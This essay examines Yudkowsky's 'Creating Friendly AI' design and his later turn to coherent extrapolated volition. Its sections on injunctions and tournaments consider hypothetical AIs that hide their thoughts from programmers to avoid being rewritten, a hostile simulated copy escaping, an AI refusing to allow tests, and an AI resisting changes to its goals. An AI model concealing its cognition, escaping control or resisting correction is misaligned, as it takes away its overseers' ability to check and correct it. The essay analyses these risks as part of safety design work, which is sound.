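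Smigrodzki asked for examples of these deep principles. Yudkowsky named the rule of derivative validity and the human habit of arguing about morality as if it were a matter of objective fact. He said that both are flawed when judged by their own standards, but survive because they are the best principles anyone can achieve, even if people can imagine better ones.

The model is a human philosopher, who must also use her existing views to revise them. Yudkowsky required only that Friendliness be at least as stable as the morality of any human, which is a low standard for something with nearly absolute power. He also had no proof that renormalization would stabilize rather than drift or discard too much. In a May 2002 discussion of goal stability, Goertzel warned that nobody can easily predict from first principles whether a complex system will be stable. He said weather researchers had also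 been fond of rule-of-thumb arguments about stability until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. Yudkowsky called his own conclusion recent and "very tentative".

### What Aileen has to learn

Yudkowsky meant the conversation between a programmer and an AI called Aileen to show what causal validity semantics would let an AI do. The programmer teaches Aileen to take its makers' horror as a warning. The lesson draws on the AIs that set out to fill the universe with copies of the programmer and couldn't understand what they themselves lacked. Aileen has to recognise such a fault in itself even when it can find nothing wrong with its reasoning.

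Aileen asks how those horrified programmers differ from the would-be kings whom an AI would be right to disappoint. The programmer answers that if everyone involved became more intelligent, people whose AI was about to replace the universe with copies of them would still object, while the would-be kings would change their minds.

Aileen then asks what it should do if greater intelligence would make every human selfish. The programmer replies that it should look back further than the people who built it. At a minimum it should respect all six billion living humans equally, and it should probably value beings who do not yet exist. Aileen points out that these more intelligent humans would disagree about whose life mattered, since each would favour their own, but would all agree that future beings had no value. It asks whether it should defy a conclusion they all reached. The programmer says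 yes, "but I would feel highly tentative about it", and asks Aileen to check anything it infers from this answer.

The programmer had just offered agreement among more intelligent people as the way to tell good objections from bad ones, but sets the test's answer aside on moral grounds when it is repugnant. That can be defended as renormalization, because a single conclusion has conflicted with many established principles. But Aileen had to ask, and received the programmer's moral opinion, rather than settling the question from its structure alone.

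Yudkowsky thought that the original document had probably said too little about redundancy. He wanted an AI with many overlapping ways of recognising a mistake, so that a badly built one could tell its makers, "Hey, you should have built me this way." To test this, he suggested that programmers stress a copy of the AI until it failed, using secure hardware reserved for this purpose. They would then teach the AI whatever would have let it notice the failure coming. Eventually they might have to switch off nine-tenths of what the copy knew about Friendliness to make it fail. After that, the AI might not let them run the test, and they would have to ask it to imagine the experiment instead.

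### What all humans have in common

Late in the document, Yudkowsky gives what he calls the actual definition of Friendliness. He divides a human mind into three layers. The panhuman layer contains the complex traits that nearly everyone shares. The Gaussian layer contains traits that vary in strength along a bell curve, such as abilities and the intensity of an emotion. The personality layer contains an individual's own beliefs and ideas. Under this definition, the AI's morality should ultimately rest on the panhuman and Gaussian layers and use nothing from its programmers' personalities.

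To generalise from individuals to humanity, he pictures each person's preference for something as a cloud, with events near the centre satisfying it strongly and events further out satisfying it less. If the AI superimposes everyone's clouds for a trait they all share, it should get a slightly larger cloud that still has a clear centre. Selfish preferences mostly cancel out because each is centred on a different person, while altruistic ones build up. He compares the selfish preferences to ordinary light and the altruistic ones to a laser.

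Yudkowsky did not want the AI simply to split the difference between competing demands. Suppose a boy says he should have all of a candy bar, and a girl says they should each have half. Giving him three-quarters would be halfway between the two proposals, but Yudkowsky thinks it would plainly be unfair. If 95% of humanity considers equal shares fair, and each of the other 5% thinks it fairest to get the entire Solar System for themselves, the 5% should not affect the result. In a population of six billion, equal shares would have 5.7 billion supporters, while the other 300 million people would each support a different plan.

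He calls what remains "programmer-independent normative altruism". This is the nearest that the document comes to a final account of F, the measure of how well a world fulfils the supergoal, and it lists no values. It tells the AI where to look for them. (In 2004 he replaced it with coherent extrapolated volition.)

Ideally, every team's AI would arrive at exactly the same solution. In case that proved impossible, Yudkowsky set three tests of "sufficient" convergence:

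| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Definitional feasibility | The solution must be at least as definite as shared human intuition. At least 95% of people would probably agree, for example, that exterminating humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis is unFriendly. |
| Navigational feasibility | The solution must be at least as good as one from any living human, or from a human mind that someone had copied into a computer and that had made itself superintelligent. Any extra risk must be small beside the risk of a planetary disaster. |
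| Normative political feasibility | Whatever an individual could gain or lose from the remaining differences must be tiny compared with what everyone gains. |

### Would different programmers' AIs agree?

Yudkowsky's main argument for convergence is that when people are asked why they hold a moral view, they give reasons they expect the listener to accept. If the listener keeps asking, the reasons tend to become more universal. Many of these reasons will be rationalisations, but even those appeal to shared principles. An AI that learns the reasons instead of the verdicts should therefore end up closer to common human ground than the person who taught it, and two AIs with different teachers should be more alike than their teachers are. If both teachers also wanted the result not to depend on them, he thought the AIs would quite probably be identical.

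Yudkowsky also argued from biology. Asked in June 2002 for evidence of shared moral traits, he referred to work by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides on why a species' complex adaptations are almost always common to all its members. This work supports the idea that people share a good deal of mental equipment, but it does not identify which parts are moral. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the document argued only that some set of shared traits existed, not for a specific set.

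His fullest account of how an AI would get from its programmers' morality to humanity's is in the same exchange. He compares a programmer's moral judgements to complicated molecules that are unique to her but contain some atoms common to everyone. One such atom might be an emotion that makes helping others feel good. In its model of the programmer, the AI could set the strength of this emotion to the human average or to the maximum and see what moral philosophy resulted. If the programmers recognised the result as more altruistic, the AI might decide that their statements had been moral because they were altruistic. It would then be relying less on the programmers in particular and more on what humans have in common.

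Somebody has to judge that this step is an improvement. People share anger and selfishness as well as altruism, so the AI needs a reason to strengthen altruism rather than the other two. Yudkowsky wrote that the standard might at first be whatever the programmers say it is, although the AI could later study how they arrive at it. In the 2001 text he sets a similar condition, saying that an AI can easily escape human rationalisation if its starting philosophy approves of altruism and disapproves of rationalisation. He adds that it shouldn't matter where this belief comes from "so long as it's there". His argument is therefore plausible for programmers who share that starting point but disagree about a great deal else, though it gives much less reason to expect the same AI from programmers who don't share it.

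Smigrodzki found a different weakness. The superimposed preferences might have a complicated shape whose centre nobody liked, and an AI that aimed for that centre would produce a world distasteful to everyone. Yudkowsky asked what Smigrodzki would do in that situation, asked for a more specific example, and suggested that the AI would use its other principles to deal with the problem.

In *FW: Understanding CFAI* (March 2002), Smigrodzki imagined that 80% of humans want to live God-fearing lives and strike down the infidels. Another 15% want to copy their minds into computers and leave for the stars, and would do nothing to stop runaway nanomachines from eating everyone left behind. The last 5% want to be nice to everybody, and would ban self-replicating nanotechnology if the religious majority needed protection from it.

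Yudkowsky answered that the 80% would want to strike down different infidels and would justify their hatreds with different falsehoods, so the hatreds would largely cancel out when superimposed and would lose their support once the AI corrected the falsehoods. This answers the example well, but it would not work for a prejudice that most people shared and that rested on no factual mistake. The agreement among Aileen's selfish humans that future beings are worthless may be such a prejudice.

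Smigrodzki pointed out that the AI would apparently be acting against the explicit wishes of most humans. Yudkowsky replied that if someone wants to shoot him, he may dodge, and a Friendly AI may stop the bullet, because his wishes about his own life take precedence over the shooter's. The principle is reasonable, but it comes from volition-based Friendliness, which the programmers would have taught the AI. The superposition could show that the programmers were right only if it yielded the same principle independently.

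By June 2002 Yudkowsky also allowed that there might be many equally good moralities, with none at the centre. He was leaning towards an AI with a "typical" morality from among them, chosen regardless of its programmers' own moral positions. Two such AIs could end up with different values and might still pass his tests if the differences mattered little to anyone.

The definition would also be hard for a young AI to apply. An AI would have to be superintelligent to separate the three layers in most of humanity, and Hibbard pointed out in May 2003 that it would need access to large numbers of people. But he and Yudkowsky both thought a young AI should be kept away from the world. If the takeoff came early, the AI would have to go through it with its goal unfinished and complete the goal afterwards. Yudkowsky thought the critical practical challenge might be to write a "definition of the definition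 of the definition" of Friendliness that a very young AI could practise filling in.

### Why the AI should care about its origins

An AI may know that its designers made a mistake and not want to correct it. The first AI in the conversations about love understood what its programmer meant but ignored him. This problem is easy to miss in the "frqendly" example, because the AI that deletes the "q" already wanted to type "friendly". A flaw in the AI's own design is a departure from someone else's plan, and the AI will treat it as an error only if it has already adopted that plan.

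Yudkowsky knew this and wrote that the causal link between humans and the AI "doesn't prove that the AI should follow human orders", or even a human purpose, and that the link would not persuade an arbitrary intelligence. His remarks about evolution support the same conclusion. A person who learns that her sense of entitlement evolved to serve her genes does not feel obliged to serve those genes better. She judges her origins by the values she has now, and an AI would do the same.

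Hibbard made a related objection, arguing that any sufficiently intelligent mind will model the events that led to its creation and judge them. He therefore thought the institute's theory of safety included what was really a requirement of intelligence. How an AI judged those events would still depend on the values it already had. Schoon was right that an AI could rebuild damaged values if it understood their sources, but it would want to only if enough of those values remained.

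Yudkowsky conceded that if someone deleted the AI's entire Friendly philosophy, the stored record of what its programmers had typed would not restore that philosophy. He hoped that the AI would then have no goals and shut down in an orderly way, because its programmers had arranged this beforehand.

Adding the motive late could also go wrong. An AI that had only external reference semantics might develop causal validity semantics by itself, but give its programmers' statements just a 10% chance of being right, or even 1%. With no other source of guidance, it would still behave exactly as if it trusted them, possibly forever. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine such an AI in charge of the world, acting on statements it thinks are almost certainly wrong.

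The AI therefore has to start out wanting to be what its makers should have made. In June 2002 Yudkowsky expressed this as "Be the AI that the best possible programmer would have built." A critic can fairly say that this is itself a value programmers would have to build in, and the rest of the design depends on it. But it specifies no particular good, and it directs the AI away from whatever its actual programmers happened to believe. Yudkowsky wrote in a May 2003 reply to Hibbard that people should give an AI their capacity for moral improvement, not "a morality frozen in time". He thought his own civilisation would almost certainly look barbaric to a later one, and that it had no more right than a single person to fix the morals of the next billion years.

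## How much had to be written in by hand

Before an AI can learn from its programmers, it needs some way to learn and some reason to listen to them. Late in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky gives a fairly long list of what a Friendly AI must start with. It includes the goal structure, an explicit decision to look for a morality that doesn't depend on the AI's makers, a prejudice against circular logic, a decision to absorb the programmers' reasons and correct them, and assorted injunctions and anchors. The AI also needs a decision to respect what people want for themselves, so that it behaves well while it is still working out the rest.

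Most of this would not be code in the ordinary sense, though a critic could call it all hand-coding. Yudkowsky's glossary explains the difference with two thermostat programs. The first turns on the heating at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74, which keeps the room at about 73, although that number may appear nowhere in the program. The second looks up a target temperature, which other parts of the system can read and change. He wanted Friendliness to work like the second program, with its content stated where the AI could examine and improve it.

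| Part of the design | What programmers supply | What the AI learns | What Yudkowsky left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and concepts | Code for the senses, and a few hand-made concepts to begin with | Most of its concepts, from experience | A working method for forming abstract concepts |
| Goal machinery | Code | Where the machinery is faulty | How a young AI would notice a flaw in the machinery it reasons with |
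| Trust in the programmers | A statement that they know about Friendliness | How reliable they are | How to check their moral judgement independently |
| Interim morality | Statements and examples about respecting what people want for themselves | Where the limits lie | How much is enough if the AI takes off early |
| Preference for convergence and against circular logic | An explicit starting decision | Why people reason this way | Why an AI without this preference would adopt it |
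| Injunctions | Short statements | The reasons for them | How a young AI comes to understand its programmers' minds |
| Emergency brake | Code | When to slow down and ask | How to measure self-improvement |
| Final content of Friendliness | A description of where to look | All of it | How to extract it from real people |

The design in *Creating Friendly AI* puts very little morality into code. Its most mechanical safety feature, the emergency brake, would save a very young AI's state and halt it if some measure of self-improvement suddenly jumped. The brake would work equally well whatever the AI's goals were, even if it only wanted to paint cars green.

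Most of the moral content is in the statements. An AI that begins by respecting people's wishes for themselves already has a rough morality that its programmers chose. Yudkowsky calls such starting views "interim results" and expects the AI to ground them in something more basic.

### Rules for an AI too young to see why

The nearest thing to a coded rule in Creating Friendly AI is what Yudkowsky calls an injunction, a planning rule that the AI applies without working through the reasons each time, sometimes even when the particular case seems to call for something else. His everyday example is leaving early for the airport. The traveller usually wastes half an hour, but missing a flight is so much worse that the habit is worthwhile overall.

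People also use such rules against temptation. A dieter who decides afresh about every cookie will probably eat too many, so she settles the question in advance. Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to carry this over to machines. An AI has no craving to overcome, so it would need an injunction against cookies only as information about the calories. Making the rule "unconditional" would not make it any stronger, just less sensitive to circumstances.

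Programmers would supply an injunction when a young AI couldn't predict an action's results or couldn't yet see why they were bad. Very simple tests could help it decide when to be careful. For example, the AI might check how many grams of matter an action would affect, and think much harder about the consequences if the number was large. It might also treat any change that mentions its own goal system as possibly dangerous, and avoid such changes until it could predict their effects. Yudkowsky noted that Eurisko's programmer had in effect imposed the same ban by putting some code out of the program's reach. But Yudkowsky's AI would hold the ban as a belief about likely harm, and could relax it as its predictions improved.

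An ethical injunction is a stricter rule that the AI should never break, because it is more likely to do so by mistake than for a good reason. Yudkowsky's main example is "Never try to conceal your actions or cognitive state from your human programmers." Suppose a young AI expects its programmers to panic and rewrite it if they find out what it is thinking. The programmers would probably be right to panic, and wanting to hide the thought is a sign that something has gone wrong with the AI.

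The rule can make sense even for an AI that is usually right, if its mistakes do enough harm. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 98 out of 100 decisions to hide something are correct and gain 10 each, while the other 2 are mistaken and lose 1,000 each. The AI gains 980 and loses 2,000, so it would do better never to hide anything.

Yudkowsky did not want this rule to last forever, since he could easily think of cases in which a superhuman AI should hide something from him. A mature AI would have to recognise that it had outgrown the rule, but a young AI that reached the same conclusion would probably have malfunctioned. He thought it would probably be safe to let the AI ignore the rule once its intelligence was well above the human level. People would abuse such an exception because they overrate themselves when a rule is inconvenient. But he expected an AI's errors about its own ability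 to be small and unrelated to what it wanted, though he had no working AI on which to check this.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that an ethical injunction could do little alone. An AI that has stopped being Friendly probably won't care about it, and one that is Friendly enough to obey it may not need it. He thought it was useful mainly because it gave the present AI and its programmers a reason to prepare together for a future version that might go wrong. For instance, they could record the AI's thoughts in readable form, in storage it couldn't alter, so that the record would show an intention to hide something before the AI had managed to hide it. This safeguard should catch every attempt at concealment, including those the future AI considers justified, because its judgement may have failed.

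The injunction takes one sentence to write, but the AI needs a great deal of knowledge to understand it. It needs a model of its programmers and their beliefs, including their beliefs about the AI, and it has to know that they draw conclusions from watching what it does. It also has to understand how correction works. An event inside the AI produces a sign on a screen, from which the programmers work out what the AI thinks Friendliness is. They compare this with their own better idea and change the AI to bring its idea closer to theirs. Hiding anything would disrupt this process. Yudkowsky admitted that the programmers would need considerable effort to supply even an outline of this knowledge.

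He thought the effort would be worthwhile because an AI that understood the rule's purpose could extend it. The AI would see that it also shouldn't disable the programmers' controls or present information misleadingly. If someone deleted the rule and every idea connected with it, the AI could work them all out again, whereas code that recognised certain forms of concealment could neither extend the rule nor recover it.

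### Why the injunctions are not Asimov's laws

In Isaac Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot", removing the First Law, which protects humans from harm, would leave a robot's brain completely unstable. Yudkowsky called this idea a "pipe dream". He argued that a mind makes decisions by thinking, and that nobody can program thoughts the way they program code. He added that no human language makes it even slightly difficult to form an unfriendly sentence. In his glossary, he dismissed Asimov's laws as a literary device based on mistaking machines for people.

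Yudkowsky also thought that a fixed rule would not last in an AI that could examine itself. Suppose programmers write special code that makes the AI believe the sky is green, whatever the evidence. A young AI will believe it. Once the AI can reason about where its beliefs come from, it will find the anomaly and correct it. To keep the false belief, the programmers would need a second rule to protect the first, then more rules to stop the AI from thinking about either. Eventually they would have to fear every improvement in its intelligence. Yudkowsky called this the "Adversarial Swamp".

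Yudkowsky contrasted such a rule with a faster method of sorting a list. If the AI wants to become more intelligent, it doesn't matter whether the AI or a programmer thought of the method first. If someone swapped in a slower method, the AI would change it back as soon as it noticed, and if someone deleted the function, the AI would write a new one. He wanted every safeguard to be like this. Programmers could add a feature that the AI couldn't yet have invented, as long as the AI would be able to invent it later.

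This meant that safeguards needed the AI's agreement. Yudkowsky thought an AI could agree to restrictions on its own power, which people find hard to imagine anyone doing, because it could consider itself as if it were someone else. A young Friendly AI would presumably recommend precautions for another AI that was new and untested, and it should reach the same conclusion when it looks at its own source code. His answers to common questions make a similar argument, though they don't mention Asimov. Asked how to stop a self-modifying AI from changing its goals, he replies, "You don't!" He says Gandhi could have decided to become evil but didn't want to, because people would have been hurt.

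The ethical injunction about concealment therefore differs from an Asimov law because the AI can check the reason for it. The AI values openness as a means to Friendliness and should give up the rule when that reason no longer applies. In the AI's infancy, an observer might not notice any difference. Yudkowsky expected the first justification for such a feature to be little more than "This is a good idea because the programmers say so". A critic can fairly call that a rule. But the injunction he develops most fully exists to keep the programmers able to correct the AI, and it contains no guidance on how to treat anyone else.

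### Practising without the safeguards

Programmers can prepare an AI only for the problems they have thought of, and success with those problems doesn't prove that it could handle others. Yudkowsky wrote that he had remained altruistic through several discoveries that overturned his whole philosophy, though no one had prepared him for them. He wanted at least as much confidence that an AI could do the same.

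His main proposal for this was the wisdom tournament, in which the AI works out how a weaker version of itself would have handled a problem. If that version would have failed, the AI looks for a general habit of thought that would have prevented the failure. The habit must not contain more advance knowledge of the answer than a human programmer had when she solved the same problem. In the hardest tournaments, the imagined AI runs on unreliable hardware, has random changes in its software, holds false beliefs about facts and ethics, and has an instinct to kill.

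The idea came from Yudkowsky's view of human history. He thought that people had developed science partly because they are biased, and moral philosophy partly because they are selfish. An AI that started out kind and clear-headed might never acquire the habits that people needed to overcome their faults. He thought that if it could still act well with "half its brain shut down", it would have a very large margin of safety when running normally.

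Tournaments would be dangerous if the AI ran a hostile copy of itself, because the copy might escape. Yudkowsky wasn't sure how to prevent this, but his best idea was for the AI to imagine the other mind's thoughts alongside its own, labelled as belonging to someone else, and to stop if the imagined mind began trying to influence the real one. He wanted one layer of protection designed for problems twice as bad as expected and another for problems ten times as bad. If the first layer ever failed, the AI should give up on tournaments, perhaps permanently.

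If tournaments in Friendliness worked, the AI could replace many of its programmers' precautions with better ones of its own. But Yudkowsky considered the tournaments a task for mature AIs, so they could not reduce what the programmers had to supply at the start.

### Teaching in order

The early lessons had to come from the programmers. The mistyped "You have been Fierndly" works as a lesson because what the programmer typed differs from what she meant. If the two always matched, the AI couldn't learn whether to follow her words or her intentions.

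Before this lesson, the AI follows a simpler rule that later statements usually replace earlier ones. Afterwards it can understand why later statements take priority, since a programmer who changes an instruction has probably noticed a mistake. It can learn to ask before acting on a small remark that would overturn much of its earlier teaching. Once it has also learned about errors of fact, it moves on to how the programmers reason about morality. Yudkowsky suggested that it discuss philosophy with them and check its conclusions about how they think.

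Even the spelling lesson requires an AI that is already capable. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI able to follow the programmer's explanation should have guessed what she meant long before. The lesson shows how an AI could connect a sentence with an intention, but not how it would acquire the idea of an intention.

Yudkowsky also gave a timetable for the main structures. He recommended that companies that seriously expected their AI to surpass people install each structure one step before the AI needed it, and supply the tenth of the moral content that accounts for 90% of the effect. He accepted that most companies would want less caution than his institute did, because they wouldn't want, for example, a data-mining system arguing with the chief executive that layoffs might be unFriendly. The institute intended to work two or more steps ahead.

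The AI would need to treat its goals as fallible by the time it could resist changes to them. Yudkowsky thought programmers could add this ability to any existing AI that stored its goals in a readable form. The ability to see its own design as a possible mistake would have to come later, because an AI can't have it until it knows that it has source code and where that code came from. But the AI would need this second ability in full by the time it understood its own architecture, so the programmers would have to recognise when they could start installing it and finish by then.

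### The theory of intelligence underneath

*Creating Friendly AI* leaves the explanation of how a machine could think to its companion paper, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. Yudkowsky summarised the theory on a mailing list in April 2001, saying that intelligence consists of thoughts, thoughts are structures of concepts, concepts come from sensory modalities, and only the modalities come directly from code. A sensory modality is a part of the AI that handles one kind of information, as the visual cortex handles sight. One reader complained that the scheme was "too static".

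On this theory, a concept such as "harm" won't work properly if programmers write it straight into the machine. *What is a codic cortex?*, a mailing-list message Yudkowsky wrote in May 2000, explains that if programmers code the higher layers directly, genuine, flexible ones can't form. Garry Kasparov, the chess champion, had no special brain area for chess. He used his visual cortex and formed powerful concepts about what he saw, while Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of moves. This is good evidence against the charge that Yudkowsky pictured values as code, because human values are at least as abstract as ideas about chess.

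Yudkowsky still expected programmers to design a great deal by hand. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes intelligence as a system of many specialised parts that depend on one another. He blames the past failures of AI on the search for a single principle that would explain everything. He suggests that neural networks and similar methods were popular partly because researchers could use them without building anything else first. He wanted programmers to design the right set of parts, which might at first form a complete but very stupid mind that could then help to build the rest. By this account, the largest part of the programmers' work would go into making the AI intelligent, and much less into specifying morality.

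The early stages would also include some hand-made concepts. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a plan posted that August, begins with getting the separate parts to work. The programmers then arrange a single thought in advance, using general machinery but choosing every concept in it. They hand-code a concept such as "three billiard balls", then "three sets of four billiard balls" and eventually "number". Next they delete "three" and test whether the AI can form the concept again in a simple world where it would be useful. Finally, the AI forms "number" without help, a step Yudkowsky expected to be extremely difficult.

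Yudkowsky guessed, optimistically, that the AI could learn noughts and crosses while it was still using hand-coded concepts of three and four. After it had learned to rewrite itself in machine code, the remaining work would look "more like teaching and less like programming". He wrote that most of the technical structure of Friendliness could go into a fairly early system, but without much real content.

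Hand-coded concepts, like the programmers' moral statements, were meant to be temporary. But the plan gives no procedure for getting the AI from "three billiard balls" to "number", and *Creating Friendly AI* gives none for getting from keystrokes to a model of the person typing. In August 2001 the institute had built nothing that could do either, and it had not reached any of the milestones.

The lack of an algorithm was partly deliberate. Yudkowsky's glossary includes a "Law of Pragmatism", under which any form of thought that can be expressed mathematically is too simple to contribute much to intelligence. He allowed very few exceptions, one of which was Bayes' theorem. Someone who believed this would hardly expect to capture human values in a formula. But the belief also left Yudkowsky without a precise account of the learning his design depended on.

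That gap gives critics a better argument than the injunctions do. If the AI had never learned to form "number" for itself, its programmers would have had to keep the version they had written. Yudkowsky planned for the AI to learn "harm", "intention" and "what someone wants". If that had failed, the programmers would have had little choice except to code those concepts, because without them the AI could not understand what they were trying to teach it.

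## The view that the design was discarded and shows little

Yudkowsky stopped believing in the design he published in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), so the debate over what it shows may be about a design he abandoned. How much that matters depends largely on his reasons. If he dropped it because it coded values, he in effect admitted the charge that early alignment work pictured values as coded rules, but dropping it for some other reason would not strengthen that charge.

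### "Structurally inescapable"

A year after publication, Yudkowsky had few doubts about the design. In the mailing-list reply of 23 June 2002 that contains the Aileen dialogue, he wrote that he felt "tentatively ready" to call it "structurally inescapable". He meant that anything he could imagine going wrong with the design should also look wrong to the AI, because the AI would see him as a programmer who makes mistakes. He had felt the same when he invented causal validity semantics in 2000 and when the document came out, and he considered two years a fairly good track record by his standards.

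Yudkowsky's correspondent, who signed himself Anand, asked him what he still needed to know to build the main parts. Yudkowsky replied that he had already fixed every such gap he knew about. Anand also asked what a reader should conclude from the document, and Yudkowsky answered, "I now know how to build a Friendly AI." He said he had written the document mainly so that someone could carry on if a truck ran him over.

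Yudkowsky was confident in the AI's ability to notice errors, and he did not claim to have chosen the right values. But his test covered only the failures he could imagine, and he later regarded that kind of test as worthless.

### When he changed his mind

Yudkowsky described the change in a series of autobiographical essays in autumn 2008. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), posted on 30 September, places it in "late 2002". The LessWrong Wiki's index of the series, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, puts the final break in 2003. His memory of the dates is unreliable, as he acknowledged. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), posted on 25 September, he admits that he is unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year", and that he can't stand reading his old writing.

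Messages from the period don't establish when Yudkowsky's view changed. One reader found a post of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see other organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, and asked whether he had written it before or after the change. In May 2003 he was still answering Hibbard's criticisms of *Creating Friendly AI*, which he called incomplete rather than wrong. He probably broke with the design in late 2002 or 2003, but he didn't immediately stop defending the document in public.

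When Yudkowsky writes in the 2008 essays that he looked back and saw a plan that would have wiped out humanity, he is referring to his 1997 proposals, not the 2001 design. At sixteen he had decided that any sufficiently powerful self-improving system would turn out well, so he saw no need to design its goals with people in mind. By 2008 he thought the 1997 design would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

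### What he said was wrong

The first fault Yudkowsky describes is in how he had thought about goals. In 2002 he was contrasting natural selection, which produces designs blindly, with human intelligence, which looks ahead. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forces a particular outcome. If the effect forces C, and C requires B, which requires A, then A and B must happen too, although nothing in the device thinks or wants anything. These three examples led him to the general idea of an optimization process, which he defines as one that squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible.

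On this view, an AI will steer the world towards whatever its utility function ranks highest, even if that is paperclips. Yudkowsky lists several things people say that sound sensible about minds with goals but not about such a process. One is talk of "an AI realizing that its goals aren't what the programmers really meant".

He doesn't mention *Creating Friendly AI* at that point, but the phrase fairly describes what causal validity semantics was supposed to achieve. It is the most specific criticism of the 2001 design in these essays. An AI won't correct its goals just because its designers describe it with the word "realize". They have to explain what physical process does the correcting and why it leads to a good result. The 2001 text gives arithmetic for some of this, as in the tables of programmer affirmations, but mostly analogies for the deeper layers.

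In 2002 a reader, Emil Gilliam, made the related complaint that Yudkowsky's theory of AI looked a lot like his theory of the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that engineers probably could not build a completely alien mind, because they wouldn't understand it while building it. By 2008 he considered this an excuse, like supposing that a flying machine needs feathers. Gilliam was criticizing Yudkowsky's 2002 paper on general intelligence, but the criticism also fits the earlier Creating Friendly AI, which uses a human philosopher as the model for an AI revising its morality.

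*My Bayesian Enlightenment* (Yudkowsky, 2008), posted on 5 October, gives the plainest account of the rejection. It opens with a mathematician who says that she has two children and that at least one is a boy. If someone had asked her whether she had a boy, the chance of two boys is 1/3. If she brought it up herself, the chance is 1/2, because a mother of one boy and one girl would have mentioned the girl half the time. Yudkowsky worked this out before he thought of himself as a Bayesian, and the programmer affirmations of 2001 rely on the same reasoning, since the AI considers what else the programmer might have typed. He could already use Bayes' theorem, but by his later account he saw probability theory as one neat tool among many and did not yet see it as a law that every reasoner must obey or do worse.

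He got that idea from *Probability Theory* by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Jaynes would solve a problem by several legitimate methods, get the same answer each time, and trace any rival answer to the step where it went wrong. Yudkowsky compared this with the plans for Friendly AI that people had suggested to him over the years, no two of which agreed. When someone said they couldn't see why their plan would fail, he thought this showed only how little they knew. He then saw that his own work was open to the same objection.

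From then on he would accept a design only if he understood it deeply enough to see that he could not do it any other way. He wrote that all his old theories fell short of this standard and weren't even heading towards it, "so I threw them out the window". The essay doesn't name *Creating Friendly AI*, but that was his longest work on the subject, and he can hardly have meant to exempt it. The claim "structurally inescapable" had rested on his failure to imagine a way out. He also gave up his distrust of mathematical accounts of intelligence and took up probability theory and decision theory, hoping to extend them to systems that examine and rewrite themselves.

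The new standard also changed his plans. In 2001 his institute had wanted money to start programming. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how hard he found it to say "I don't know how to do this yet" in a field that respects people who are ready to write code. He had made careful arguments for accepting the risk of going ahead without full knowledge. He later compared them to clever reasons for stepping where there might be a landmine.

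In none of these accounts does he give the coding of values as a reason for dropping the design.

### What he proposed instead

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes Yudkowsky's thinking as of May 2004. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not really help him. Fred has decided on box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second sense Fred's volition.

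The proposal is for a superintelligent AI to do for humanity what a helpful friend would do for Fred, but on much harder questions. The AI would model the people now alive and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would act where those predicted wishes agree. If Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, the AI might find that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that he would be horrified by the idea if he hated Steve less. His volition would then not include the murder.

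The AI would also track how far to trust its predictions, using three rough measures that Yudkowsky suggested. Spread is high when a person's future wishes are unpredictable. Muddle is high when they contradict each other, as with someone who wants a banana only until he gets one. Distance is high when the predicted wish would be hard to explain to the person as he is today. As each measure rose, Yudkowsky wanted the case for making something happen to weaken much faster than the case for preventing something, so that a warning from people's wiser selves would count even if nobody living could follow their positive advice. If the predictions became too chaotic, a young AI would call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

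He called this procedure an initial dynamic, meaning a starting point for finding out from humanity what should come next. Its first serious output might be a different procedure, or code for something other than a Friendly AI.

| | Definition of 2001 | Definition of 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the values | Traits that nearly all humans share, reached by way of a few programmers | Everyone now alive |
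| What the AI works out | The altruism left when it superimposes people's preferences | What people would want with more knowledge, thought and growth |
| Why hatreds should drop out | People hate different targets, so their preferences cancel | The same reason |
| When people still disagree | The AI relies on its other moral principles | The AI leaves options open, or the attempt fails visibly |
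| Moral rule in force at the start | Respect what each person wants for himself or herself | No guaranteed individual rights |
| Check on the result | The AI's own search for its makers' errors | The same search, and possibly a human judge |

The fifth row is a real reversal. Yudkowsky wrote that he had once ruled out even the smallest interference with a person who had not consented, and that he was no longer sure. He argued that if the AI starts by consulting humanity as a whole, humanity can still decide to leave everything to individuals, but if it starts by giving each individual control, no later step can change the rules for how individuals affect one another. The programmers would then have to get those rules exactly right the first time. He accepted that 80% of humanity might turn out to want to exclude the other 20%, but he still refused to write in a bill of rights. He guessed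 that if he listed ten rights, at least three would be wrong.

Programmers would still have to define what counts as knowing more or thinking faster, and specify the order in which to apply these changes, precisely enough for a machine to carry out. They would "choose and teach" an intelligent AI to do the predicting, since Yudkowsky thought writing an ordinary program to do it was hopeless. They might appoint what he called a Last Judge, someone broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, they could try another definition, but he thought three tries was about the limit for honest people. A choice among three options amounts to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). He conceded that the programmers would have a large effect anyway, because "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

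### From a correctable goal to a well-specified one

The essay also revises his account of how an AI should hold its goal. In 2001 he had wanted an AI that could doubt its goals and, eventually, its whole goal system. In 2004 the first task on his list is to maintain "a well-specified abstract invariant", a target that stays the same each time the system rewrites itself. The hardest task is to find an invariant that doesn't automatically kill everyone. He also lists easy ways to wipe out the species, and one is to build a self-modifying system that is "probabilistic in nature" and has no fixed target.

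His example for that last item is directed evolution, so it isn't the repudiation of the earlier design that it first appears to be. The AI in *Creating Friendly AI* also had a fixed target, since it aimed at something outside itself. The difference is that he now relied more on humans to specify the target properly and less on the AI to notice that they hadn't.

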